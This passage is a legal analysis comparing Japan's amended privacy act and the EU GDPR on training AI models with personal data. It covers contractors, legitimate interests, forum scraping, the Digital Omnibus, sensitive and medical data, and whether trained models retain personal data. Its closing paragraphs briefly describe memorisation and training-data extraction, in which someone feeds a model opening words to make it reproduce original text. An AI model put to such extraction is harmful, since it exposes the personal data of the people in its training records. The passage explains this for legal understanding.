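| Training the developer's own models | Not allowed | Allowed, if announced and within the definition |
| Combining the chains' records | Only as separate totals | Allowed, probably without matching individuals |

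As clients, the chains have to choose a suitable contractor, sign a proper contract and monitor how the contractor handles the data. Watanabe stresses that each client owes this duty separately, so each chain still has to do its own checking even if the retailers' trade association picks the developer and supplies a standard contract. The exemption replaces this duty with the duties to announce and agree. He describes the exemption as shifting the burden more than reducing it, and advises companies to consider first whether outsourcing would be enough.

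Outsourcing probably wouldn't suit the forecasting project. Watanabe cites the PPC's published answers to businesses, which rule out matching individuals across clients' data and suggest that a contractor should not mix different clients' records. The developer would need to keep three separate systems, calculate totals for each chain and add up only the totals. This would work for a report on how much green tea the three chains sold in Kita ward last month, but it's a poor way to train a model that needs to learn from the individual sales of all three. A single chain that only wants forecasts for its own shops doesn't have this problem, and outsourcing would be simpler for it.

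The amendment also tightens the limits on contractors. Until now, the law has restrained them mainly through the client's duty to supervise them. The new Article 30-3 directly forbids contractors from handling data beyond what the client's task requires, with narrow exceptions such as legal obligations and emergency rescue. Watanabe says a contractor may not pool several clients' data or use the data to train its own models, improve its own products or search for potential customers.

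A contractor cannot avoid the rule by calling the extra use "quality improvement". If the developer in Osaka wants to keep the forecasting model for itself, it will have to become a recipient under the exemption and be named in the public notices.

A contractor that follows detailed instructions and makes no decisions about how to handle the data, such as a company that scans paper forms, can be exempt from many of the act's other duties if the contract covers the points the PPC's rules require. Watanabe thinks an online AI service will usually not qualify if it uses its customers' prompts and chat logs to improve its model, because it is then deciding for itself how to use the data.

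The GDPR makes a similar distinction between a "controller", which decides why and how to use data, and a "processor", which handles data on a client's behalf. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data, for instance by training its own model on a client's records, counts as a controller for that use.

Article 30-3 has no transitional rule for existing contracts, although the act has transitional rules for children's data and facial recognition. A Japanese company that signed a five-year cloud contract in 2025 allowing the provider to train its models on customer data will need to renegotiate before the main provisions take effect.

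## Legitimate interests as the European basis for AI training

Private companies in the EU that train AI models on personal data without consent usually rely on legitimate interests, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The French regulator, the CNIL, expects developers to choose this basis most often (*Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2026). It first issued that advice on 19 June 2025, together with a sheet on web scraping (Inside Privacy, *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on Legitimate Interest*).

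A developer has to meet three conditions. It must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh its own. It should assess all three before it starts and keep a written record that regulators can check.

The main guide to how this test applies to AI is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, asked for it in September 2024 because national regulators had no common position. The board listed what regulators should consider and left decisions about particular models to them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, add worked examples for companies that train on scraped data. The EDPB took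 comments on the draft until 30 October, and IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, a commentary for privacy professionals, predicts only small changes in the final version.

### The three conditions

The first condition is easy to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB's examples include a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law. The CNIL would reject an interest mainly where the planned system has nothing to do with the organisation's activities, or where nobody could legally deploy it. A system that reads office workers' emotions from their faces would usually fail for the second reason,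 because the EU's AI Act bans most such systems.

The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how customers will use it. Both regulators let the developer describe the objective instead, for example whether the model is commercial or for research, and whether outsiders will use it. But in the final balancing test, the CNIL gives a vague interest like "providing new services to its users" less weight than one specific enough for a regulator to judge the benefit.

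The second condition, necessity, requires that the data help achieve the purpose and that there be no less intrusive way of achieving it. A developer does not meet this condition if a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose. Otherwise, regulators ask whether less personal data would be enough. For example, the developer might scrape 50 relevant sites instead of the whole web, replace names with invented ones, or use synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records.

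Much depends on how well the alternative has to work. The EDPB's 2026 draft refers to an "equally effective" alternative. More training data often improves a model a little, so a developer can often argue that no smaller dataset is equally effective. A footnote in the board's 2024 opinion points to a stricter view, which Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an advocate general (an independent adviser to the Court of Justice), put forward in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents. He argued that the alternative only has to work adequately, even if the more intrusive method works better. If regulators took that view, a developer might have to use much less personal data, even if the resulting model were slightly worse.

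Necessity can be harder to show for a company that knows the people concerned. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. A social network, unlike a scraper, can ask its users in the same way.

The third condition is the balancing test, which decides most disputes about AI training. Regulators count benefits to users and the public as well as to the company. The CNIL's examples include speech recognition that helps disabled people fill in official forms, and open-source models that researchers can inspect. Regulators weigh these benefits against people's control over their data, their privacy and their freedom of expression, since people may post less if they believe that machines copy everything they post. Financial and location data weigh heavily even though they are not special category data, and so does any data about children. Regulators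 also consider how likely harm is, so a model that can repeat someone's phone number on request is a bigger threat than one whose developer has tested for this problem and fixed it.

People's reasonable expectations matter a lot in the balancing test. Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, the individual's interests could override the developer's where people do not reasonably expect the further use of their data. According to the EDPB, mentioning AI in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that people expect this use. The CNIL gives the example of an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on conversations between clients and coaches. Clients expect those conversations to stay confidential, so the platform needs their consent.

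If the balance comes out against the developer, it can add safeguards and weigh again. Only safeguards that go beyond its existing legal duties count. Deleting phone numbers that the model doesn't need is ordinary data minimisation and earns no credit. The 2024 opinion lists measures that might:

- waiting for some time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can object;
- letting people opt out in advance without giving a reason;
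- erasing data on request even where the GDPR gives no right to erasure;
- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data.

The line between duties and extra safeguards can move. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which marks the pages crawlers should stay out of. In 2024 the board listed respect for these files as a possible extra safeguard, but its 2026 draft lists it under data minimisation, which the GDPR requires of every developer. A developer may therefore get no credit in the balancing test for obeying robots.txt, and may breach the GDPR by ignoring it, even before that test is applied.

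### A developer scraping public forums

Suppose a developer in Utrecht plans to copy 15 years of posts from 60 public do-it-yourself forums to train an assistant that answers questions about home repairs.

The developer's interest is commercial, specific and real, so it meets the first condition. Under the second, it has to explain why it can't use manuals and textbooks instead. It can reasonably answer that manuals don't show how ordinary people describe a noisy boiler. But it doesn't need usernames, profile pages or the off-topic boards where members discuss personal matters such as divorce, so it has to leave those out.

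The balancing test at first somewhat favours the developer, because home repair is rarely a sensitive subject, anyone can read the forums without logging in, and the members knew they were writing in public. But some posts contain an address, an account of a burglary or a question about building a ramp for a husband with multiple sclerosis. The last is special category data, for which the developer also needs an Article 9 exception. The developer therefore skips forums that block crawlers, masks names and addresses, and removes duplicate posts, because models are more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. It also publishes the list of forums and accepts objections for three months before training begins.

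This resembles an example in the EDPB's 2026 draft that the board took almost word for word from the CNIL. In the example, a developer of a text model uses only freely accessible sources whose authors clearly made the content public, and leaves out works whose copyright holders have objected. It also limits memorisation and harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. Both regulators conclude that such a developer will generally pass the balancing test.

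The example leaves out that people on forums also write about others. If a member complains that a named plumber turned up drunk, the plumber has not made anything public. Every large forum contains information that people have posted about others, so the Utrecht developer would have to argue that masking names protects the plumber well enough.

Small changes to the facts could change the result:

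| Change to the facts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The forums use robots.txt or CAPTCHAs to keep crawlers out | Fails if the developer scrapes them anyway, in the CNIL's view; counts against it in the EDPB's |
| Only logged-in members can read the posts | Counts heavily against the developer, which should leave them out |
| The crawler's access reveals more than visitors see, such as hidden timestamps | The developer should leave out the extra data |
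| The source is a closed group of 5,000 people with names and email addresses | The developer has to tell each person about the scraping |
| The forums are for teenagers or for people with depression | Probably fails |
| The stated purpose is "new services", with indiscriminate collection and no protection against memorisation | Fails |
| The forum's owner trains a search assistant on public posts, with a notice on the homepage and an easy opt-out | Generally passes |
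| The owner adds private messages | Probably needs consent |

The two regulators differ slightly on the first of these changes. The CNIL considers that scraping can never be within people's expectations if the developer ignores a site's robots.txt file or CAPTCHA. The EDPB treats such barriers as one factor that makes it less likely that people expected the scraping.

Neither regulator gives a clear answer for a forum that says nothing about scraping. The EDPB says that users can expect scraping where the platform is open, does not prohibit it and tells them that it may happen, but not where the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training. Many older forums neither warn users about scraping nor prohibit it, often because their operators wrote the rules before anyone trained language models. The EDPB adds only that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

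Users' privacy settings also matter. BCLP's *Web scraping for AI training in France* reports that the CNIL penalised Kaspr, which collected contact details from LinkedIn, including those of people who had restricted who could see them. Kaspr sold a tool for finding people, so the harm was more direct than with a repair assistant, but the reasoning would apply to any developer that copies posts whose authors had limited their audience.

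If the Utrecht developer buys a collection of forum posts, it must still pass the test. The EDPB treats the seller and the developer as each responsible for their own processing, so the developer has to justify training on posts that it did not select, which may be harder.

### Whether mass scraping can pass

A developer with a list of 60 repair forums is a favourable case for the balancing test. Developers trained the large general-purpose models on a substantial part of the public web, and there is a serious argument that no balancing test can justify that.

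The Dutch regulator took roughly this position in May 2024, when it said that scraping by private organisations was almost always illegal. It relied partly on the view that a purely commercial interest can't be legitimate. The Court of Justice rejected that view in the tennis case five months later. The remaining arguments concern people's expectations and their right to object.

Someone who asked a forum in 2009 how to get rid of a difficult lodger expected other members to answer, and perhaps expected people to find her post through search engines. She could not have expected a company to train a language model on it. Recital 47 refers to what people can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection", but it is unclear how this applies to scraped data. The forum collected her post in 2009, but the developer collected it in 2026, when most people had heard that AI companies scrape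 the web. Using the later date favours developers, and it would let companies make scraping expected by doing it for long enough.

The argument that people cannot easily object is stronger. The GDPR lets a developer proceed without consent partly because people can object. To object, though, they have to know which company holds their data, and the EDPB accepts that a scraper may often not have to inform them individually. It also acknowledges that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. An objection is therefore most useful before training, when people are least likely to know about the training. Scale also weakens the developer's case, because in a 2023 case against Meta the Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was so extensive and unexpected.

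Developers can reply that expectations are a factor in the balance, not a separate condition. Recital 47 says only that people's interests could prevail where they don't expect a use. One post has a tiny influence on a model with billions of parameters, and if the developer prevents memorisation, the post's author may suffer no harm, while millions of people use the model. Since a scraper can't obtain consent, rejecting legitimate interests would effectively ban most training on public text, and the GDPR contains no such ban. Search engines also copy the web on a vast scale without asking, and European courts have allowed this as long as people can have results about themselves removed.

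The comparison with search engines is of limited help because a search engine can stop showing a page within days, while AI developers find it difficult to remove data from a trained model. Opt-out lists and waiting periods let people object before training, when an objection can still work, but a person would have to find every developer's list and give each developer her old usernames. Developers have a good argument that training is within people's reasonable expectations, at least for posts they deliberately made public, but a weak argument that people can effectively object.

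By the regulators' reasoning, selective scraping with strong safeguards can pass the legitimate interests test. A crawl of most of the web would be much harder to fit within the conditions in the EDPB's favourable example. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements accordingly. Developers could use this criticism to argue for looser requirements, though opponents of scraping could equally argue that nobody should collect data if they can't meet the existing ones.

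The CNIL's sheet on scraping, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), says that scraping is not unlawful in itself and needs to be assessed case by case. But the CNIL has also called for a specific law on scraping, which suggests that it would prefer not to rely entirely on individual balancing tests.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and AI. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package is meant to cut compliance costs, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029.

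The part of the Omnibus on the AI Act is a separate law and has moved much faster. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It has been in force since July and postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). It did not change the GDPR's rules on training data, so reports that "the Omnibus" is already law can mislead developers.

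Three of the proposed GDPR changes matter for AI training.

#### Legitimate interests

The Commission proposed a new Article 88c that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI where the processing is necessary. The article would keep the balancing test, with particular attention to children, and would not apply where another EU or national law requires consent. It would also require safeguards, including careful selection of sources, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object.

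The proposal would have changed less than the headlines suggested. AI development already counts as a legitimate interest if the developer describes it properly, and the proposal would have kept the necessity and balancing tests. Its rule on objections was stricter on developers than current law, under which a person who objects must give reasons relating to her particular situation and the developer can sometimes refuse.

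The member states agreed their own version in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes it as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. The AI provision is now Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen, it allows companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen adds that many providers already do this, but its legality was disputed.

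The campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if AI is involved. It says the law would assume that a company's interest prevails, even for people who have never been its customers. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also describes the Council's position as weakening data protection. On the business side, Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, cited by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, thinks the AI provisions in the Commission's original proposal create more problems than they solve.

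noyb's reading probably goes too far if the final law keeps the reference to Article 6(1)(f), since that provision contains the necessity and balancing tests. A court could hold that Article 88bis confirms which basis developers may use without deciding whether they meet its conditions. But developers would certainly argue that the legislature had already struck the balance in their favour, and a clearer text would prevent years of litigation.

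noyb is on firmer ground about safeguards. By its account, the Council's article refers only to the existing right to object and the existing duty to take suitable technical and organisational measures, both of which apply anyway. If so, the member states have dropped the unconditional right to object, which was the Commission's best answer to the problem that people can't effectively resist scraping. White reports more neutrally that the Council added clarifications on the legal basis and on the need for appropriate safeguards.

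#### Sensitive data left in training sets

Often no Article 9 exception covers the special category data that gets past a scraper's filters. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB suggests that a Court of Justice ruling on search engines may help developers who collect such data incidentally and do what they can to prevent it, but it stresses that this is not a general exemption.

The Commission proposed writing an exception into the GDPR itself. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data, and remove any they later found in the training data or the model. If removal took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant retraining the model, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

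The Council also wants to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards, according to White.

The Commission's exception is narrower than Japan's. It would cover sensitive data that a developer collected despite trying to avoid it, much like the PPC's approach in its 2023 warning to OpenAI. The Japanese exemption also covers public sensitive data that a developer collects on purpose.

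#### The definition of personal data

The Commission's third change could have had the largest effect because it concerned when the GDPR applies. Under it, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could.

If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to an AI developer, the records would remain personal data for the hospital. They would not be personal data for the developer if it had no reasonable means of identifying the patients, and it could then train on them without needing a lawful basis. Under Japan's APPI, whether records that a business hands over count as personal data depends on whether the supplier can identify the people, as the example of the three retailers showed.

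The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in September 2025, when it held that coded, or pseudonymised, data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it. The Commission presented its proposal as a clarification of that case law, but the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed it in a joint opinion. White reports that they were concerned about its effect on pseudonymised data, and that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

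The member states agreed with the regulators. They had resisted the new definition since February 2026, and their October position keeps the existing one and adds standards for pseudonymisation. A developer that receives coded hospital records would therefore have to rely on the Court's case law, which depends on the facts of each transfer.

#### Where the proposal stands

None of these GDPR changes is law at the end of 2026. The Council's text is a negotiating position, and talks with Parliament and the Commission cannot begin until Parliament has one too. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found that Parliament's political groups were still far apart. Cornelißen expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and warns that every line could still change before a final agreement.

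The change to the definition of personal data seems the least likely of the three to survive, because both the Council and the regulators oppose it. A provision on legitimate interests seems more likely to pass, since the Commission and the Council both want one, but its safeguards are undecided. Until a provision is adopted, developers in the EU have to apply the existing three-part test.

### Who strikes the balance

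Japan's amended law has rough counterparts to the first two conditions in its rules on purpose and need, but none to the third. The Diet has already balanced the interests involved for statistics creation as a class. If the PPC excludes risky activities, it will also do so through general rules rather than case by case.

If the repair assistant's developer were in Osaka instead of Utrecht, the exemption, once in force, would let it collect even the post about the husband with multiple sclerosis without consent, provided it met the statutory conditions. Article 30-2 does not require the developer to consider whether the wife expected this when she wrote the post.

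The Japanese approach should be cheaper and more predictable once the PPC has finished its rules, but it takes less account of the facts of each case. For example, the statute treats a public forum about boilers and a public forum about depression alike unless the PPC's rules or the general ban on improper use distinguish them. The European test can treat them differently, but it requires a long assessment whose result a regulator may reject years later.

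European regulators have made the test somewhat more predictable with their examples. A developer that copies every feature of the favourable text-model example can be fairly confident of passing, but it is still responsible for the judgement. If a regulator decides in 2029 that the Utrecht developer misjudged the balance, the developer's training will have been unlawful from the start, even if it kept every promise in its notice. A developer in Osaka that has kept its promises faces a different risk: the PPC may decide that its model never counted as statistics creation.

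## Health, belief and other sensitive data

Under the GDPR, legitimate interests can justify training on a forum post about a noisy boiler. If the post also mentions the writer's diabetes, the developer needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise prohibits any use of special category data such as health information. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. Japan's APPI has no such general prohibition, only the consent rules that the 2026 amendment relaxes for creating statistics.

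### What counts as sensitive

Both laws protect information about race, belief and health, but each also lists items that the other does not. The Japanese list is partly in the APPI itself and partly in a Cabinet order, available in English as Japanese Law Translation's *Order for Enforcement of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003).

| Information | APPI | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
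| Race or ethnic origin | Sensitive | Article 9 |
| Religious, philosophical and political beliefs | Sensitive, as "creed" | Article 9 |
| Health | Medical history, disabilities, check-up results, and doctors' advice, treatment and prescriptions | Article 9, for all data about health |
| Sex life and sexual orientation | Not listed | Article 9 |
| Trade union membership | Not listed | Article 9 |
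| Genetic data | Some test results | Article 9 |
| Facial recognition data | Separate rules in the 2026 act | Article 9, if used to identify someone |
| Criminal record | Sensitive, including arrests | Article 10, a separate rule |
| Having been the victim of a crime | Sensitive | Not listed |
| Social status, such as descent from an outcast community | Sensitive | Not listed |

The two laws differ more on health data than the table shows. In Japan, pulse readings that a smartwatch maker collects from its customers are not sensitive data under the PPC's guidelines, because they are unrelated to a check-up or treatment. In the EU, they would usually be health data.

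Sexual orientation is probably the most serious omission from Japan's list of sensitive data. A developer in Japan may collect it like ordinary information, unless it came from the EU under the adequacy decision, in which case the Supplementary Rules require the stricter treatment given to listed data. Facial recognition data is also not on the list. Watanabe stresses that the 2026 act puts it in a separate category, so businesses can still collect it without consent, but they will have to tell people and usually stop if someone asks.

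### The exceptions in Article 9

Most of the ten exceptions in Article 9 have little to do with AI. For example, one lets trade unions keep lists of their members, and another lets lawyers handle evidence. A private developer usually has three realistic options: the person's explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", or an EU or national law that permits research with suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that processing under an Article 9 exception also needs a lawful basis under Article 6.

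Scrapers have a particular problem because they collect sensitive and ordinary data together. In its 2023 Meta judgment, the Court held that if a company cannot separate the two when it collects them, a single sensitive item extends the prohibition to the whole set. Taken literally, this rule could make a collection of a billion web pages unlawful because of one sentence about somebody's diabetes. In 2025, a court in Cologne declined to apply the rule that way to Meta's AI training. The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for sensitive data that gets past a developer's filters.

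### Information that is already public

Article 9(2)(e) of the GDPR covers data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning the person the data is about. Information that anyone can read qualifies only if that person published it.

In the Meta case, the Court held that a person has "manifestly" made data public only if they intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make it accessible to the general public. Visiting a dating site does not meet this test, and clicking a "like" button meets it only if the user has chosen settings that show the click to everyone.

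The Court limited this exception in October 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court accepted that he might have made that fact public, but held that this did not entitle Meta to gather other data about his sexual orientation from apps and websites and use it for advertising. The exception therefore covers what a person has disclosed, but not other data on the same subject.

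Under Japan's new exemption, by contrast, the information only has to be public when the business collects it, whoever published it. Article 20(2) of the APPI already has an exception for sensitive information made public by certain publishers, including the person concerned, public bodies, academic institutions and news organisations, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Watanabe's two examples, the public profile and the newspaper report, seem to fit that older exception.

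The amendment adds sensitive information published by people the older Japanese exception doesn't cover, such as neighbours, former spouses and anonymous forum members. Under the GDPR, a developer could not use the "manifestly made public" exception for any of this. A company relying on the older Japanese exception can use the information for any lawful purpose it has specified, while the new one limits the company to creating statistics and requires it to announce a model in advance.

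Suppose a woman with Crohn's disease writes about her treatment under her own name on a blog that anyone can read. In the EU, a developer has a good argument that she has manifestly made her illness public. The developer would still have to pass the legitimate interests test, and she could say that she was writing for other patients and never expected a company to train a model on her symptoms. If she had written in a members-only support group, the exception for data manifestly made public would not apply.

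A blogger who writes about her own health mentions in one post that her sister takes antidepressants. The sister has published nothing, so a European developer has no obvious exception for that sentence, and its software may not be able to tell whose illness the post describes. A developer in Japan can already collect what the blogger wrote about herself, but it needs the sister's consent to collect the sentence about her until the amendment takes effect. After that, it can collect the sentence without consent, but only for statistics creation.

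The two laws differ more sharply on a newspaper report that a court convicted a named accountant of embezzlement in 2016. Article 10 of the GDPR lets a company process data about convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. It has no exception for information that is already public. National law may add one, and Dutch law does so for criminal data that the person has manifestly made public, but that would not help here because the newspaper published the conviction. Countries also exempt journalism from many of the GDPR's rules, but a developer that copies a newspaper's archive to train a chatbot would struggle to claim that exemption.

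A careful European developer would therefore try to filter out such reports or mask the names in them. Some will still get through, and the developer's best argument is then to compare itself with a search engine. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that the rules on sensitive data and convictions apply to search engines, but mainly when someone asks them to remove a result. As with scraping in general, the comparison is weaker for a model that has already learned from the report.

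In Japan, a criminal record is special care-required information, but any business can already collect this one without consent because a news organisation published it. If only an anonymous website had named the accountant, the business would need the new exemption.

### Unpublished medical histories

The exemption's rules on sharing are not limited to public information, so a hospital can give an AI developer unpublished diagnoses. Ochiai (2026) thinks the exemption could be widely used in medicine (*Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*).

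Once the government had confirmed this in the Diet, medical records became the main subject of the dispute. The magazine FACTA, in *「個情法」改悪* (2026), reports that Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance accused the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, of doing whatever businesses told him, and that the Japan Medical Association had called the plan "extremely dangerous". The office of the politician Ryo Koriyama (郡山りょう事務所, 2026) objected more broadly in slides published in June on the Constitutional Democrats' website. It presented the APPI's history as a series of steps that strengthened protection, and warned that the bill could shift the law towards moving data around without involving the people the data describes.

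The amendment that the upper house committee rejected would have removed all sensitive information from the exemption, affecting far more than hospitals. Developers who scrape the web would still have needed consent to use sensitive details such as those about the blogger's sister, and would have had to keep filtering out such text, which they can't do reliably.

Other proposals were less drastic. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance wanted pseudonymisation to be the rule for medical histories, and a Liberal Democratic member suggested separate guidelines for medicine and other fields, according to Watanabe. The government left pseudonymisation to the PPC's rules and guidelines.

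#### The law on medical research data

Critics also argued that the amendment made the general privacy law looser than the special law on medical data. Under the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act of 2017, a hospital can give patient records to a government-certified operator without the patients' consent. The hospital must notify patients beforehand, and they can refuse. The operator then anonymises or pseudonymises the records and supplies them for research. Under the statistics exemption, the recipient needs no certification, and nobody has to notify patients individually or let them refuse before the transfer.

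According to Watanabe, the government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The APPI covers every industry, and the exemption is limited to creating statistics. The government added that certification would restrict who could enter the scheme and so defeat the aim of getting data used. This explains why the government did not want certification, but it does not answer most of the critics' question. If a hospital's records are sensitive enough to require a certified recipient under the 2017 act, it's hard to see why a public notice and a contract should be enough when the recipient is an ordinary AI company.

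Part of the comparison favours the government, because the statistics exemption permits less use of the data than certification does, although it is easier to qualify for. A certified operator can link one patient's records from several hospitals and supply researchers with data on individual patients, with their names removed. The exemption probably does not allow matching across services, and the recipient may not pass the records on.

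#### Doctors' duty of confidentiality

A hospital that meets every condition of the exemption could still face a problem under criminal law, because Article 134 of Japan's Penal Code punishes doctors who disclose a patient's secrets without a justifiable reason. The maximum penalty is six months' imprisonment or a fine of 100,000 yen.

A parliamentary vice-minister of health told the lower house that sharing records under the exemption would not automatically be lawful under that article. A court would look at whether the disclosure was appropriate in all the circumstances. Compliance with the APPI's conditions on publication, security, written agreement and reuse would count in the doctor's favour but would not be decisive. The exemption removes the APPI's consent requirement but leaves the duty of confidentiality in place.

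This could restrain hospitals more than the APPI does. Lawyers can check whether a notice is online and a contract has the right wording, but they can't be sure how a judge would weigh the value of a cancer model against the privacy of 200,000 patients. Until the guidance is clearer, many hospitals will probably prefer to ask for consent or use another route.

#### What the two houses asked for

The fourth item in each house's resolution concerns sensitive data, and Watanabe compares the two. The lower house asked only that businesses take sufficient security measures and supervise their contractors properly, to prevent leaks and misuse. The upper house asked for more:

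- the PPC should make the handling of sensitive information for statistics creation a priority in its supervision;
- revised guidelines should explain how sharing medical histories fits with doctors' confidentiality and the ethical guidelines for medical research;
- where other laws have their own rules, the government should respect them and make sure businesses know about them.

Watanabe sees this as a way to restore, through guidelines, some of the restraint that the upper house had just refused to put in the act. But a guideline that explains the duty of confidentiality cannot change the Penal Code. In practice, the resolutions may mainly lead the PPC to inspect hospitals and their partners before it inspects supermarkets.

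#### A hospital's scans

Suppose a company wants to use 200,000 abdominal scans from a hospital in Osaka to train a model that finds pancreatic cancer early. The scan files usually carry the patient's name in a header, which software can delete in seconds, but the radiologists' written reports may mention names in the middle of a sentence. The minister, a former emergency doctor, used a very similar example in the Diet, follow-up images of pancreatic cancer, and said that the names were unnecessary.

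The example suggests that the government expects hospitals to share scans under the exemption. If so, the example supports the more literal reading of statistics creation, under which training can qualify even though the model will later be used to identify individual patients who may have cancer. But the minister was talking about names, so it would be unwise to treat his remark as a ruling on which models qualify.

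The hospital could also use the APPI's exception for academic research. Ochiai points out that the amended act expressly counts hospitals as research institutions, which was previously unclear. Watanabe adds that the exception will centre on joint research and will not cover product development presented as research. A project that a hospital and a company actually run together might qualify, but one in which the hospital only supplies the scans probably would not.

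A hospital in Lyon would need an Article 9 exception as well as a lawful basis. It could ask each patient for explicit consent or rely on French law on health research. Under that law, a project generally has to follow one of the CNIL's standard methods or get the CNIL's authorisation, and patients must normally be told and be able to object. An assurance that the model contains only general patterns would not remove these requirements, because the scans are health data when the company receives them.

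From 2029, the company should also be able to apply to a public body for access to health records under the European Health Data Space regulation, which includes training AI among its permitted purposes. The regulation obliges hospitals to make the data available, which Japan's exemption does not. But that body must approve each project, the company must analyse the records in a secure environment without taking them away, and patients can opt out. Like Japan, the EU will therefore let companies train on medical records without consent, but with much more control over how they do it.

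*医療等情報の収集方法、患者の識別子について* (2026), a Cabinet Office paper for a study group on medical data, includes opinions noting that the European scheme makes sharing compulsory and is open to companies for innovation. The group is working on a separate Japanese framework, partly to let researchers analyse different kinds of data together through a common patient identifier (Cabinet Office, *医療等情報の利活用の基本的な理念について*, August 2026). Hospitals that need to link data this way may eventually use the new framework instead of the exemption.

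### Religion inferred from photographs

People can sometimes infer sensitive facts from data that doesn't state them. A developer that scrapes ten million public photographs will collect pictures of women in headscarves, men in skullcaps and families outside churches, and many viewers would guess these people's religion.

Japanese law mostly treats such photographs as ordinary personal information. Under the PPC's guidelines, information that only allows someone to infer a sensitive fact, such as a record of buying or borrowing religious books, is not special care-required personal information. A developer can therefore collect the photographs without consent under the ordinary rules on purpose and notice, and does not need the new exemption.

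European law is stricter, but exactly how strict is unclear. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the online publication of officials' declarations of interests, including the names of their partners. The Court held that a partner's name could reveal someone's sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied. On the same reasoning, a photograph of a woman in a headscarf could be data about her religion. The EDPB had taken a narrower view in its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, under which footage of someone in a wheelchair is special category data only if the operator uses it to deduce something sensitive.

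The milder view, that Article 9 covers a photograph only when someone uses it to infer a sensitive trait, is hard to reconcile with the Meta case. The Court said there that the prohibition applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information. Yet almost any photograph reveals something about race, health or belief, and Article 9 would be unworkable if it covered all of them. A developer that trains a general image model can argue that it never links any picture to a religion, but it loses that argument if it labels the pictures by religion. It may not be able to rely on the fact that a woman posted her photograph publicly either, because she may have meant to show her friends a new bicycle rather than to publicize her religion.

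In Europe, a developer who wants a model to infer the religion of people in photographs must also consider the AI Act, which bans systems that categorise individuals by religion using biometric data such as facial features. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that uses only clothing.

Japan has no equivalent ban. Watanabe classes AI that infers an individual's political leanings or medical history as outside the statistics exemption or high-risk, and a religion classifier would presumably be treated the same way. But this may not stop a developer from building one, since the developer can collect the photographs without the exemption. In the Diet, the government said that the APPI's existing ban on improper use and sector-specific discrimination rules would deal with harmful profiling. Both houses passed resolutions asking the government to keep studying the matter, and mentioned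 software that infers people's beliefs from their purchases and the advertisements they view.

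## Whether a trained model still contains personal data

Japan's exemption for AI training rests on an argument with three steps:

1. Training extracts general patterns from a large body of records.
2. The finished model is therefore not information about any individual.
3. So training poses little risk to the people in the records.

Before the amendment, the PPC had already said in its published answers to businesses that a trained model's parameters are not personal information as long as they have no link to a specific person. The government took the same position in the Diet. Watanabe reports that it limited the exemption to results that no longer have any such link.

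The first step is largely true, but the second doesn't follow from it. A model can learn how discharge letters usually read and also retain part of one patient's letter. If it retains part of the letter, the case for not requiring the patient's consent is weaker.

### How models memorise

Grammatical patterns help a language model predict most sentences, but not a phone number or an unusual surname. The model can predict those only by memorising them, and it is more likely to memorise those that appear repeatedly in its training data.

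A model can reproduce a memorised passage by accident in an ordinary conversation. In training-data extraction, someone tries to make it reproduce one, usually by giving it the opening words and checking whether it continues with the original text.

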